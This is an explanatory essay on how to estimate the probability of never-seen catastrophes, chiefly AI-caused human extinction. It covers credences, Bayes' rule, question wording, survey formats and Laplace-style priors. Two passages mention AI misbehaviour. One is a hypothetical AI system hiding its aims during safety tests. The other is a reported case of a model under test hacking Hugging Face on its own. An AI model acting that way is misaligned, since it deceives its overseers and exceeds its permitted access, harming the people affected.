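# Estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened

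## What it means to put a probability on a one-off catastrophe

Estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe means putting a number on how likely an event is when it has never happened before. Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is the example that currently draws the most attention, and all-out nuclear war is another. Estimates of ordinary risks come mostly from counting past cases, as when an insurer divides the number of house fires by the number of houses. An unprecedented catastrophe provides no past cases to count, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. People who estimate such risks therefore rely on indirect evidence, expert judgement and the mathematics of probability, and they disagree about how much the resulting number is worth.

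That disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), backed Coxon and wrote of the possibility that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted, he gave no calculation, but he did give a reason for worry, which was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI smarter than any human). The figure was his own and not the company's, and he later added that the risk from present models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

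Readers could not tell what the 10% was based on. Amanda Shendruk (2026) wrote in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the figure sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something others did not. Jake Gold (2026) complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people take such a figure for an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinctions by AI. Some accounts also got basic facts wrong. Shendruk and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) both misstated the deadline as 2030, and L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* attributed the figure to Coxon instead of Hubinger.

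Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe "not unreasonable" and then said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford (2026) reports both remarks in *The problem with P(doom)*, whose title uses the AI industry's shorthand for that probability. The remarks can both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because the word "probability" has two meanings.

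### Credence and chance

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief that an event will happen, stated as a probability. A *chance* is the frequency with which the event would occur in repeated trials of the same process. Suppose people know that a coin is biased but not which way. A credence of 50% in heads is then sensible, even though they know the chance of heads is not 50%.

The classic way to define a credence is through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out a definition in which a person's credence is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Someone with a credence of 10% thinks 10p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1. This definition works slightly less well for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers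 fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

Treating probabilities as prices for bets, even imaginary ones, can expose contradictions between them. Jane Booker's *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a chapter on judging the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, describes experts who give an event a probability of 0.05 and later give 0.90 to its not happening. Suppose such an expert sold one ticket on each outcome at those prices, each paying a dollar if that outcome occurred. The expert would collect 95 cents and owe a dollar whatever happened. Philosophers call this sure loss a Dutch book, and a person avoids it by keeping to the ordinary rules of probability. These rules only exclude contradictions, so a credence of 0.01% in extinction is as consistent as one of 99%, provided the person gives the remainder to survival.

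Chance is harder to define, because the next decade will happen only once. A coin tossed once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias, so counting actual outcomes can't give the chance of a single event. The repeated trials have to be hypothetical. We can imagine many decades that start from today's position and differ in details nobody controls, and the chance of extinction is the fraction that end in it. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis rejects this approach too, because he thinks there is no fact about which results an endless series of tosses would have produced. He treats chance as a property of the single toss. The arithmetic below works on either view.

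Hubinger's figure is a credence, so Hinton can consistently think it reasonable while denying that anyone has a method for finding the chance. The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in The Irish Times, arguing that published estimates reveal little about the world because they are so scattered (from below 1% to about 30% in two studies, with different definitions and deadlines). The scatter does show that at least some forecasters are far from the chance, if there is one, but not that every forecaster's reasons are equally bad. Those reasons have to be examined directly because, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* puts it, "probabilities carry no authority by themselves".

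### Ignorance and randomness

A credence can fall short of certainty because of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, or *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. Uncertainty about whether a fair coin will land heads is aleatory before the toss. It becomes epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, because looking would remove it. The credence in heads is 50% in both cases, and *It's all in your head* (2026) takes this as a reason to express both kinds of uncertainty as personal probabilities.

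Engineers have a practical reason for separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. On that definition, the boundary depends on the model as well as the world. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes this explicit, noting that an analyst who studies a process in finer detail can turn apparent randomness into ignorance. Earthquake hazard specialists still insist on separating the two, as *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes, and on showing the epistemic part in full to anyone who uses the estimate.

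More data does not always reduce ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden fact has two equally likely values and fully determines the outcome of interest. Data from ordinary operation contains no information about the hidden fact, so the outcome stays as uncertain as a coin flip no matter how much of that data is collected. A single observation of another type removes the uncertainty completely. Something similar could hold for AI. If a dangerous tendency appears only in systems far more capable than today's, we might learn very little about it from another thousand uneventful days with today's systems.

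### Odds and Bayes' rule

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds are convenient because they make it easy to revise a credence when evidence arrives. The *prior* is the probability someone holds before a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability held after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. In its simplest form, Bayes' rule is then

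posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, and researchers then discover that a new type of AI system hides its aims during safety tests. This person thinks the discovery had a 60% probability if a catastrophe is on the way and a 20% probability if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds of catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which gives a posterior probability of 25%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 imagined worlds, 100 are heading for catastrophe, and researchers make the discovery in 60 of those. They also make it in 180 of the 900 safe worlds. Catastrophe therefore follows in 60 of the 240 worlds where the discovery occurs, or 25%.

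The 60% and the 20% are invented here, and in a real case somebody would have to judge them as well. Bayes' rule keeps a person's numbers consistent with one another, but it doesn't make the inputs accurate.

### When the chance itself is unknown

Next year's rainfall could be any of many amounts, and its probability distribution covers them all. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a single number, its chance, fixes the whole distribution. If the chance of extinction is 3%, the chance of survival is 97%. Critics of these estimates often object that the underlying distribution is unknown, which for a yes-or-no event means only that the chance is unknown.

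If we don't know the distribution, we know neither the chance of the catastrophe nor how likely each possible chance is. A factory manager who does not know whether a particular machine is faulty can usually look up what share of such machines are, but nobody can look up what share of civilisations that build advanced AI face a 20% chance of catastrophe and what share face a 0.01% chance. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, classes existential threats as "uncertainty" rather than "risk" because there are no cases from which to build a distribution. It still allows people to state percentages, as long as everyone understands them as levels of confidence.

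What a person can do is divide their credence among the possible chances. Lewis works through an example with a coin. Someone gives 27% of their belief to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%. Their credence in heads should be the average of the three chances, each weighted by the belief it has:

(0.27 × 50%) + (0.22 × 35%) + (0.51 × 80%) = 62%.

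Someone might be undecided between two accounts of AI. On one, control is easy and the chance of extinction is 0.01%. On the other, control is hard and the chance is 20%. If they give each account half the weight, their credence in extinction is 0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 20%, or 10.005%, even though the chance is not near 10% on either account. Hubinger's ">10%" could have come about this way, but the post doesn't show whether it did.

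The value of a single bet depends only on the average of the possible chances. Imagine 20,000 tickets that each pay £1 if the catastrophe happens, half of them in worlds where the chance is 0.01% and half in worlds where it is 20%. One ticket pays out in the first group and 2,000 in the second, so a ticket drawn at random is worth just over 10p. A buyer who felt certain that the chance was 10.005% would pay the same. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, the decision analyst Ronald Howard (1988) extends this result to any decision that someone must make before getting more information, and stresses that the right figure is the mean of the possible chances, not the median. If someone gives 90% of their belief to a chance of zero and 10% to a chance of 100%, the median is zero but the mean is 10%, so a ticket priced at the median would be free despite being worth 10p.

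The argument about a figure like 10% is almost entirely about how much belief the 20% account deserves. Halving the weight on that account lowers the answer to about 5%, while replacing 0.01% with one in a billion leaves it at 10%.

People often soften such numbers by saying that they reflect uncertainty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab a 10% figure can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", whereas the public hears it as it would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. But if the 10% is the speaker's average over the possible chances, the public is hearing it correctly for a one-time decision, because being unsure of the chance doesn't make the bet any safer.

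Not everyone accepts the averaging rule. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) discusses the best-known evidence that people don't follow it, which comes from Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in unknown proportion. Many people prefer the known urn when betting on black, and also when betting on white. No set of credences fits both choices, because black and white from the unknown urn would each need a probability below 50%, yet the two must add up to 100%. A strict Bayesian has to call these people irrational, which some philosophers find drastic. The rule also requires weights, so it gives no number to someone who declines to divide their belief between 0.01% and 20%.

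### Why the spread still matters

Three people can all report 10% and hold very different views about the chance.

| Belief about the chance | Credence now | Credence on learning the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half the weight on 0.01%, half on 20% | about 10% | 0.01% or 20% |
| 90% of the weight on zero, 10% on certain doom | 10% | 0% or 100% |

People who assign the same probability to an event should all pay the same today for one ticket that pays out if it happens. They should respond quite differently to news if they differ in how widely they spread their credence over the possible chances, because that spread governs how far evidence can move the probability. In an extreme case from Lewis, a person who is completely sure that a coin is fair keeps a credence of 50% in heads even after seeing 86 heads in 100 tosses. Philosophers call this steadiness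 resilience, and a person's credence can be resilient without being justified.

The spread also matters when an event can happen more than once. Howard's example is a group of nuclear power plants. With the numbers used above and two plants of the same design, someone certain of a 10% chance of failure gives a 1% probability to both plants failing, while someone split between 0.01% and 20% gives it 2%. If the first plant fails, the person who was certain stays at 10% for the second. The other goes to almost 20%, because a failure is 2,000 times more probable if the chance is 20% than if it is 0.01%. Extinction can happen only once, so any evidence that shifts belief from one possible chance to another has to come from something other than an earlier extinction.

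Some problems have far more of this evidence than others. Weather forecasters have many past cases to check their probabilities against, and new observations arrive continuously. Forecasters who start from different priors reach similar estimates once they have seen enough of the same record.

Nuclear war has few or no past cases but plenty of relevant evidence. Booker counts two uses of nuclear weapons, both in the Second World War, plus close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan interpreted the same history differently, with Waltz concluding that deterrence works and Sagan that it is prone to fail. Human extinction caused by AI has never happened, but it too has relevant evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* recounts that in July 2026 a model OpenAI was testing, acting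 on its own, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Harford points out that smaller losses of money or life can be observed and may hold lessons about larger ones. To use the hack as evidence about extinction, someone has to judge a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely such a hack would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it were not. Most of the disagreement is over that judgment.

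Some questions come with no evidence at all, such as the color of a ball drawn from an urn that nobody has looked into. Someone who assumes the urn holds black and white balls may give black 50%, and someone who thinks it might also hold red ones may give black a third. Their answers differ only because they listed different possibilities. In evidence theory, a rival to ordinary probability, black gets a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, which amounts to leaving the question open. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937, in a passage that *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* quotes, that there is no scientific basis for any probability of a European war or of the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know." Those are odd examples of having no evidence, because in 1937 there were decades of copper prices to study and armies were visibly rearming.

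## Defining the event and wording the question

Hubinger's estimate included an outcome (AI kills all humans) and a deadline (within the next decade), which is more than many published figures include. It didn't specify whether a few thousand survivors would count as extinction, how directly AI would have to cause the deaths, or what governments would do in the meantime. Someone whose view of the future stays the same can give answers that differ a hundredfold depending on these details, so two people's numbers are comparable only if both answered the same question.

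### How many people have to die

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, researchers asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions resolved within about a year. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the answers on biological risks, the organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as a world population below 5,000.

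With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe requires 800 million deaths, while extinction requires the deaths of 99.99994% of people. Vasco Grilo gave the extinction figure in a comment on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023). Grilo suspects that many people who answer a question about extinction are actually picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. A 99.99% loss would still leave 800,000 people alive.

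Whether the survivors then die out is a separate judgement. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* quotes the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who estimates only a 1% to 10% chance that a catastrophe would directly cause extinction if it killed 90% of people, wrecked infrastructure and changed the climate. Without the damage to infrastructure and climate, Rodriguez thinks extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

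Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10% probability and thinks 1 in 100 such catastrophes would cause human extinction. Their probability of extinction is 0.1%. Someone else might also give a catastrophe 10%, but expect it to be a hostile AI system that keeps going until nobody can oppose it. If they think that catastrophe would have a 50% chance of causing extinction, their probability of extinction is 5%. The two people agree on the probability of a catastrophe, but their probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of 50.

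A milder version of this appears in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. If we roughly treat each pair of medians as one person's views, the expert gives a 30% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, and the superforecaster gives 11%. The expert's probability of extinction is six times the superforecaster's because the expert thinks a catastrophe is 2.2 times as likely to happen and 2.7 times as likely to cause extinction if it does.

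Other authors define a catastrophe differently. *Extinction of the human species* mentions a proposal to call a disaster a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, a threshold that Covid-19 met by most estimates of excess deaths. The estimates for pathogens that Williams collects also use different definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord's 3.3% is for an "existential catastrophe" by 2120, a term that covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 0.17% to a population loss above 95% by 2100. Definitions don't explain all of the variation, because the tournament's biological experts and superforecasters answered the same extinction question and still disagreed. The median was 1.01% among the experts, only seven of whom answered, and 0.012% among the superforecasters.

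A question about human extinction also has to define "human". Williams explains in a post on the questions about the long-run future that the organisers counted biological creatures as human if they were descended from people alive in 2022, could have children with them, or would be classified as human by a panel of biologists. Humanity would therefore count as extinct in a world of contented digital minds with no biological people left. Someone who expects and welcomes that world would have to report a high probability of extinction.

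### Which deaths count as due to AI

Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills 2 billion people. Some respondents would put this under AI and others under biological weapons, and both choices are reasonable. A narrow wording counts only deaths that an AI system causes against the wishes of the people running it. A broad wording counts every death that would not have happened without AI, which could include deaths in a nuclear war between two countries racing to build it.

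The broad wording leads to double counting. If someone puts extinction by AI at 3% and extinction by pathogens at 1%, and half of the pathogen scenarios involve an AI-designed virus, both figures include those scenarios. The combined probability is 3.5%, not 4%.

Whether an epidemic began with a laboratory accident may stay in dispute for years, so the tournament's organisers planned to count such cases as fractions of an event. If a panel of experts later put the probability that an epidemic had started in a laboratory at 30%, it would count as 0.3 of an event. This method requires surviving experts, so it could be used for a catastrophe but not for human extinction.

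### By when

If the annual risk *r* stays the same, the probability of extinction within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A survey of 395 people in the United States, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, found median estimates of 1% for extinction within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. At a constant risk, 1% in 50 years would become 2% in 100 and just under 10% in 500. The medians instead imply a risk of about 4% in the second half-century and about 2% in each half-century after that. Respondents may think the second half-century will be the most dangerous, or they may have just chosen round numbers.

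A question about when an event will happen can give a date and ask for the probability, or give a probability and ask for the date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, asked for the probability of a milestone within 10, 25 or 50 years in some questions, and for the year by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90% in others. Consistent answers would produce the same curve either way, but the experts' answers differed between the two versions on every prediction question, so the researchers averaged them.

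A distant deadline can also hide a disagreement about timing. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director described a later study of 22 people. The group worried about AI gave it a 25% probability of causing extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. Asked about bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the groups answered 40% and 30%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. But the 1,000-year question also counted outcomes where half of humanity dies and life gets much worse for the rest, and this looser threshold could explain some of the convergence.

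### Assumptions about policy and progress

The tournament asked for all-things-considered probabilities, which already include each person's guesses about future laws and safety work. Williams counts this as a limitation, because a reader can't separate the guess about policy from the guess about danger. The alternative is a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an event on the supposition that some other event has happened. A person who gives catastrophe 30% if nobody restrains AI development and 5% if governments do, and who thinks restraint has a 40% probability, has an overall figure of

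(0.6 × 30%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 20%.

A minister needs the conditional estimates of 30% and 5% to judge what restraint would achieve, because the unconditional 20% is of very little use for this.

Readers easily mistake a conditional probability for an overall one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. The question assumed "unimpeded AI development" and included outcomes that leave people alive. The 70% can't be compared directly with the tournament experts' median of 3% for AI extinction, because the two figures describe different events and one comes from a self-selected audience, the other from a panel.

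If a question asks how likely a catastrophe is given some other event, that event needs to be defined as carefully as the catastrophe. Both groups in the 22-person study put the probability of "powerful AI" arriving by 2100 at about 90%. The organisers had defined the term as AI that outperforms humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Karger suspects that the groups still pictured different things, and that the sceptics had a less dramatic change in mind.

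The table follows one imaginary forecaster through all of these choices.

| Event | What the forecaster thinks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | | 20% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left by 2100 | 1 catastrophe in 10 ends this way | 2% |
| The same, because of AI | AI is behind half of those cases | 1% |
| The same, by 2036 | A tenth of that risk comes so early | 0.1% |
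| The same, if no government restricts AI | Risk is three times the average | 0.3% |

### Percentages against "1 in X"

The format of the answer can affect an estimate even more than the event being estimated. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to what the tournament's participants had said.

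The institute then asked the same people again, this time giving them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning at some point in one's life and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller than the first median, and the median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller.

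The change replaced percentages with odds and also introduced new examples, though people usually describe it only as a switch to odds. ("1 in X" is a probability, since 1 in 20 means odds of 1 to 19, but the difference is negligible for rare events.) Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One argued that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and see "1 in a million" when they read about lotteries, so each format suggests its own range. Another expected the list of rare events to have the bigger effect. A third proposed listing the rare events as percentages in one survey and common events in "1 in X" form in another.

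A follow-up survey provides some evidence that the examples mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the rarest ones, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no idea of the scale, or used the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely". The original median of 1 in 15 million, slightly lower than the listed chance of a newborn becoming president, is consistent with both explanations. In either case, people whose answers change by a factor of 750,000 without any news about the world did not have a definite credence for the survey to record.

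Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the probability of extinction at around 15%.

It is less clear whether experts are affected too. An employee of the institute, replying to the commenters in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The critic who had raised the issue replied that a smaller effect could still be huge, and asked whether the median AI expert might have said 1 in 50,000 under a different wording. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet run the test on either group.

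*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament participants' answers to annual risks and leaves out those who gave exactly zero. For extinction by AI, the middle 90% of the remaining answers run from about 1 in a million by 2100 to more than a third. So plenty of participants gave tiny numbers without seeing a list of rare events. We still don't know what the people who wrote 3% would have written if they had seen the list.

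### What goes wrong near zero

People mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, then overestimate its probability once asked to think about it. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking people for their estimate changes it. Stated beliefs and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* includes a field study in which, immediately after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk of another had fallen but acted more cautiously.

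*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* found in two experiments that mock jurors gave more weight to the claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match. A question about AI that opens with a vivid story of how the world ends could raise people's probability estimates in the same way, although the experiments were about murder trials.

Because a probability can't be below zero, someone whose considered view is 0.01% can err downwards by at most 0.01 percentage points, but upwards by almost 100. If 95 people answer 0.01% and five misread the question and answer 50%, the mean is about 2.5%. The median stays at 0.01%, which is one reason to prefer it here, but it will also be wrong if most people err in the same direction.

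### Whether small differences are worth recording

Making forecasters state a number adds useful information, according to the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities. It bases this on the results of the Good Judgment Project, a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting. Those results count against the view of some foreign policy analysts, described in *Value of Precision* (2017), who prefer phrases such as "a fair chance" because they think a number conveys arbitrary detail.

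How much accuracy a good forecaster loses by rounding a very small probability depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose a forecast of 0.1% is correct, in that 1 in 1,000 such events happens, and the forecaster rounds it up to 1%. The quadratic score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and the rounding adds 0.000081 to the average penalty. Rounding a correct 45% to 50% adds 0.0025, 31 times as much. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Under this score, rounding 0.1% to 1% adds 0.0067 to the average penalty, more than the 0.0050 added by rounding 45% to 50%. Rounding 0.1% down to zero is worse still under the logarithmic score, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

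*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the quadratic scoring rule treats 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same. But a 0.1% chance of a major hurricane may not justify any preparation, while 1% may justify a lot of it and 10% may mean evacuating the city. Such differences matter for extinction too, so the logarithmic score is a better guide to how much information rounding loses, provided the forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%.

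Nobody has shown that people can distinguish between probabilities far below 1% for one-off events. According to Morris, some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent replied in a comment on Morris's post that the errors probably aren't symmetrical, because people rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%. They are therefore more likely to overestimate such a probability as 0.001% than to make the opposite mistake.

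### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare the event with risks of known size. Karger tried this by asking Rodriguez, the interviewer, to estimate the probability that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then moved to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Karger gave the answer as roughly 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said nobody yet knew whether the method helps on average.

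The comparisons also have to cover the same period as the question. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, puts the annual risk of death from an earthquake in the United States at 1 in 9 million. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the risk is about 1 in 115,000. A respondent who uses the annual figure as a benchmark for a question about the period to 2100 will give far too low an estimate.

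Answers in the form "1 in X" avoid decimals, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%. It also notes that people find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%" and have trouble comparing "1 in X" figures when X differs. It suggests giving a number in more than one format. A survey could similarly show respondents their answer as both a frequency and a percentage, and let them change it.

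Pinsent proposes asking for the order of magnitude first. Respondents choose a range, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. On paper, a logarithmic scale serves the same purpose. If an ordinary 10-centimetre line runs from 0 to 100%, a mark for 1% sits a millimetre from the zero end and a mark for 0.01% is indistinguishable from zero. A logarithmic line gives every factor of ten the same length, but where it ends can affect the answers. A respondent who vaguely marks the middle will give 1 in 1,000 if the line ends at 1 in a million, and about 1 in 30,000 if it ends at 1 in a billion.

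Methods that work for common events can fail for rare ones. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists who had to mark several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1 and seemed to space their marks to look attractive. The researchers then asked them to picture 100 patients with a given set of characteristics, which was nearly impossible because the cancer is rare. The specialists were also asked to compare the probabilities with lotteries, but they found many of the lotteries hard to imagine.

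The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test such methods in 2023. According to Morris, it planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but only a few hundred people had answered so far, and he did not know whether the result would hold up.

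### Checking answers against each other

Nested questions cover events that each include the next, such as the deaths of at least 10%, 90% and 99.99% of people. The probability can't rise as the threshold rises, or fall as the deadline moves later. Grilo guesses that taking people through intermediate thresholds would considerably lower their estimates of the probability of extinction.

Other checks need some arithmetic. In Pinsent's example, a respondent puts the probability of extinction from all pathogens at 1% and from natural pathogens alone at 0.8%. That leaves 0.2% for engineered pathogens, which implies that natural ones are four times as dangerous. Suppose the respondent objects that engineered pathogens are ten times as dangerous as natural ones. If they keep the 0.8%, engineered pathogens get 8% and the total rises to 8.8%. If they keep the total of 1%, natural pathogens drop to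 about 0.09% and engineered ones get about 0.91%. The respondent has to decide which of the two original estimates they believed more and revise the other.

The graduates' answers about the distant future fail a check of this type. Their median year for human extinction was 2500, and their median for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, the 9 billionth baby would be born around 2092. The two medians may come from different people, but Williams notes that even a very low birth rate would produce at least 10 billion more people before 2200.

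Answers that seem to contradict each other can also reveal a missing question. In the tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to mass deaths from engineered pathogens, but the two groups roughly agreed about laboratory escapes and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have answered related questions inconsistently, or that the experts may have been thinking of a cause that no question covered, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

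Coherence checks test the ratios between answers, so they can't detect an error that multiplies every answer by the same factor. Someone who gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe from any pathogen and 0.09% from a natural one would pass, as would someone who gives 0.001% and 0.00009%.

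## Finding a starting number when the event has never happened

There has been no all-out nuclear war in the about 80 years since 1945. Dividing the number of such wars by the number of years gives zero, which can't be the right probability for next year, since a single year without one would also give zero. Statisticians have several rules for getting a usable estimate when there are no past events. Each rule adds an assumption about the probability, and with no events to count, the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

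### Laplace's rule and its rivals

The best-known method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance every year, that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that we consider every value of that chance from 0 to 100% equally likely before seeing the record.

A thought experiment gives the answer without calculus. Suppose the annual chance of the event is a random number between 0 and 1. Each year also gets its own random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens in any year whose number is below the chance. (If the chance is 0.3, a year's number falls below it 30% of the time.) After 80 years without the event, the chance must be the lowest of the 81 numbers drawn so far. The event happens next year only if next year's number is lower still. That new number is equally likely to take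 any of the 82 places in the ranking, so the probability that it comes lowest is 1/82, or 1.2%.

If the event has occurred in *s* of the past *n* years, the general formula for its probability next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the ordinary frequency with two imaginary years added to the record, one with the event and one without.

A prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys puts extra weight on probabilities near 0 and 100%. This is equivalent to adding half a year with the catastrophe and half a year without it to the 80-year record, so the estimate for next year is 0.5/81, or 0.6%. Someone who doesn't know even the rough scale of the probability might instead give equal weight to each factor of ten between 1 in a billion and certainty, which leads to an estimate of about 0.08%.

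| Prior | No record | 80 years, no events | 80 years, 8 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every chance (Laplace) | 50% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| Extra weight near 0 and 100% (Jeffreys) | 50% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Equal weight on each factor of ten down to 1 in a billion | 4.8% | 0.08% | 9.9% |

With no wars in the record, the highest of the three estimates is 16 times the lowest, whereas with eight wars they would be within about a percentage point of each other. Eighty years without a war are good evidence against an annual chance of 10%. But they are almost as likely at an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 (92%) as at 1 in a million (over 99.9%), so the choice between those two has to come from the prior. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, make the same point about existential risk in general,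 where evidence is too sparse to outweigh a poor prior.

The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the annual chance, above which 80 quiet years would be surprising, without using a prior. If the annual chance is *p*, the probability of 80 quiet years is (1 − *p*)<sup>80</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. The name comes from a shortcut for approximating the bound by dividing 3 by the number of years. The bound doesn't mean that the chance has a 95% probability of being below 3.7%, since that claim would need a prior. It also doesn't show where below 3.7% the chance lies.

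Laplace knew that his rule was for people who know nothing beyond the historical record. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, but he added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident. People also know a lot about nuclear war besides the number of years without one, so 1.2% is only a starting point, to be adjusted in light of other evidence.

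### When there are no trials

The world has had no years with superintelligence. If only those years count, Laplace's rule and Jeffreys' prior both give a probability of 1/2 for a catastrophe in the first one, and the upper bound is 100%.

The results get stranger over longer spans of time. With no record, we survive *m* periods only if the unknown chance of catastrophe per period is the lowest of *m* + 1 random numbers, which has a probability of 1/(*m* + 1). The probability of a catastrophe in the next 50 years is therefore 50/51, or 98%, if we count in years, 5/6 if we count in decades, and 1/2 if we treat the 50 years as one period.

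All three answers are meant to express complete ignorance, but they start from different beliefs. Giving equal weight to every possible annual probability puts half the weight on values above 50%, which would make 50 years without the catastrophe very unlikely. Giving equal weight to every possible probability per half-century is a much milder assumption.

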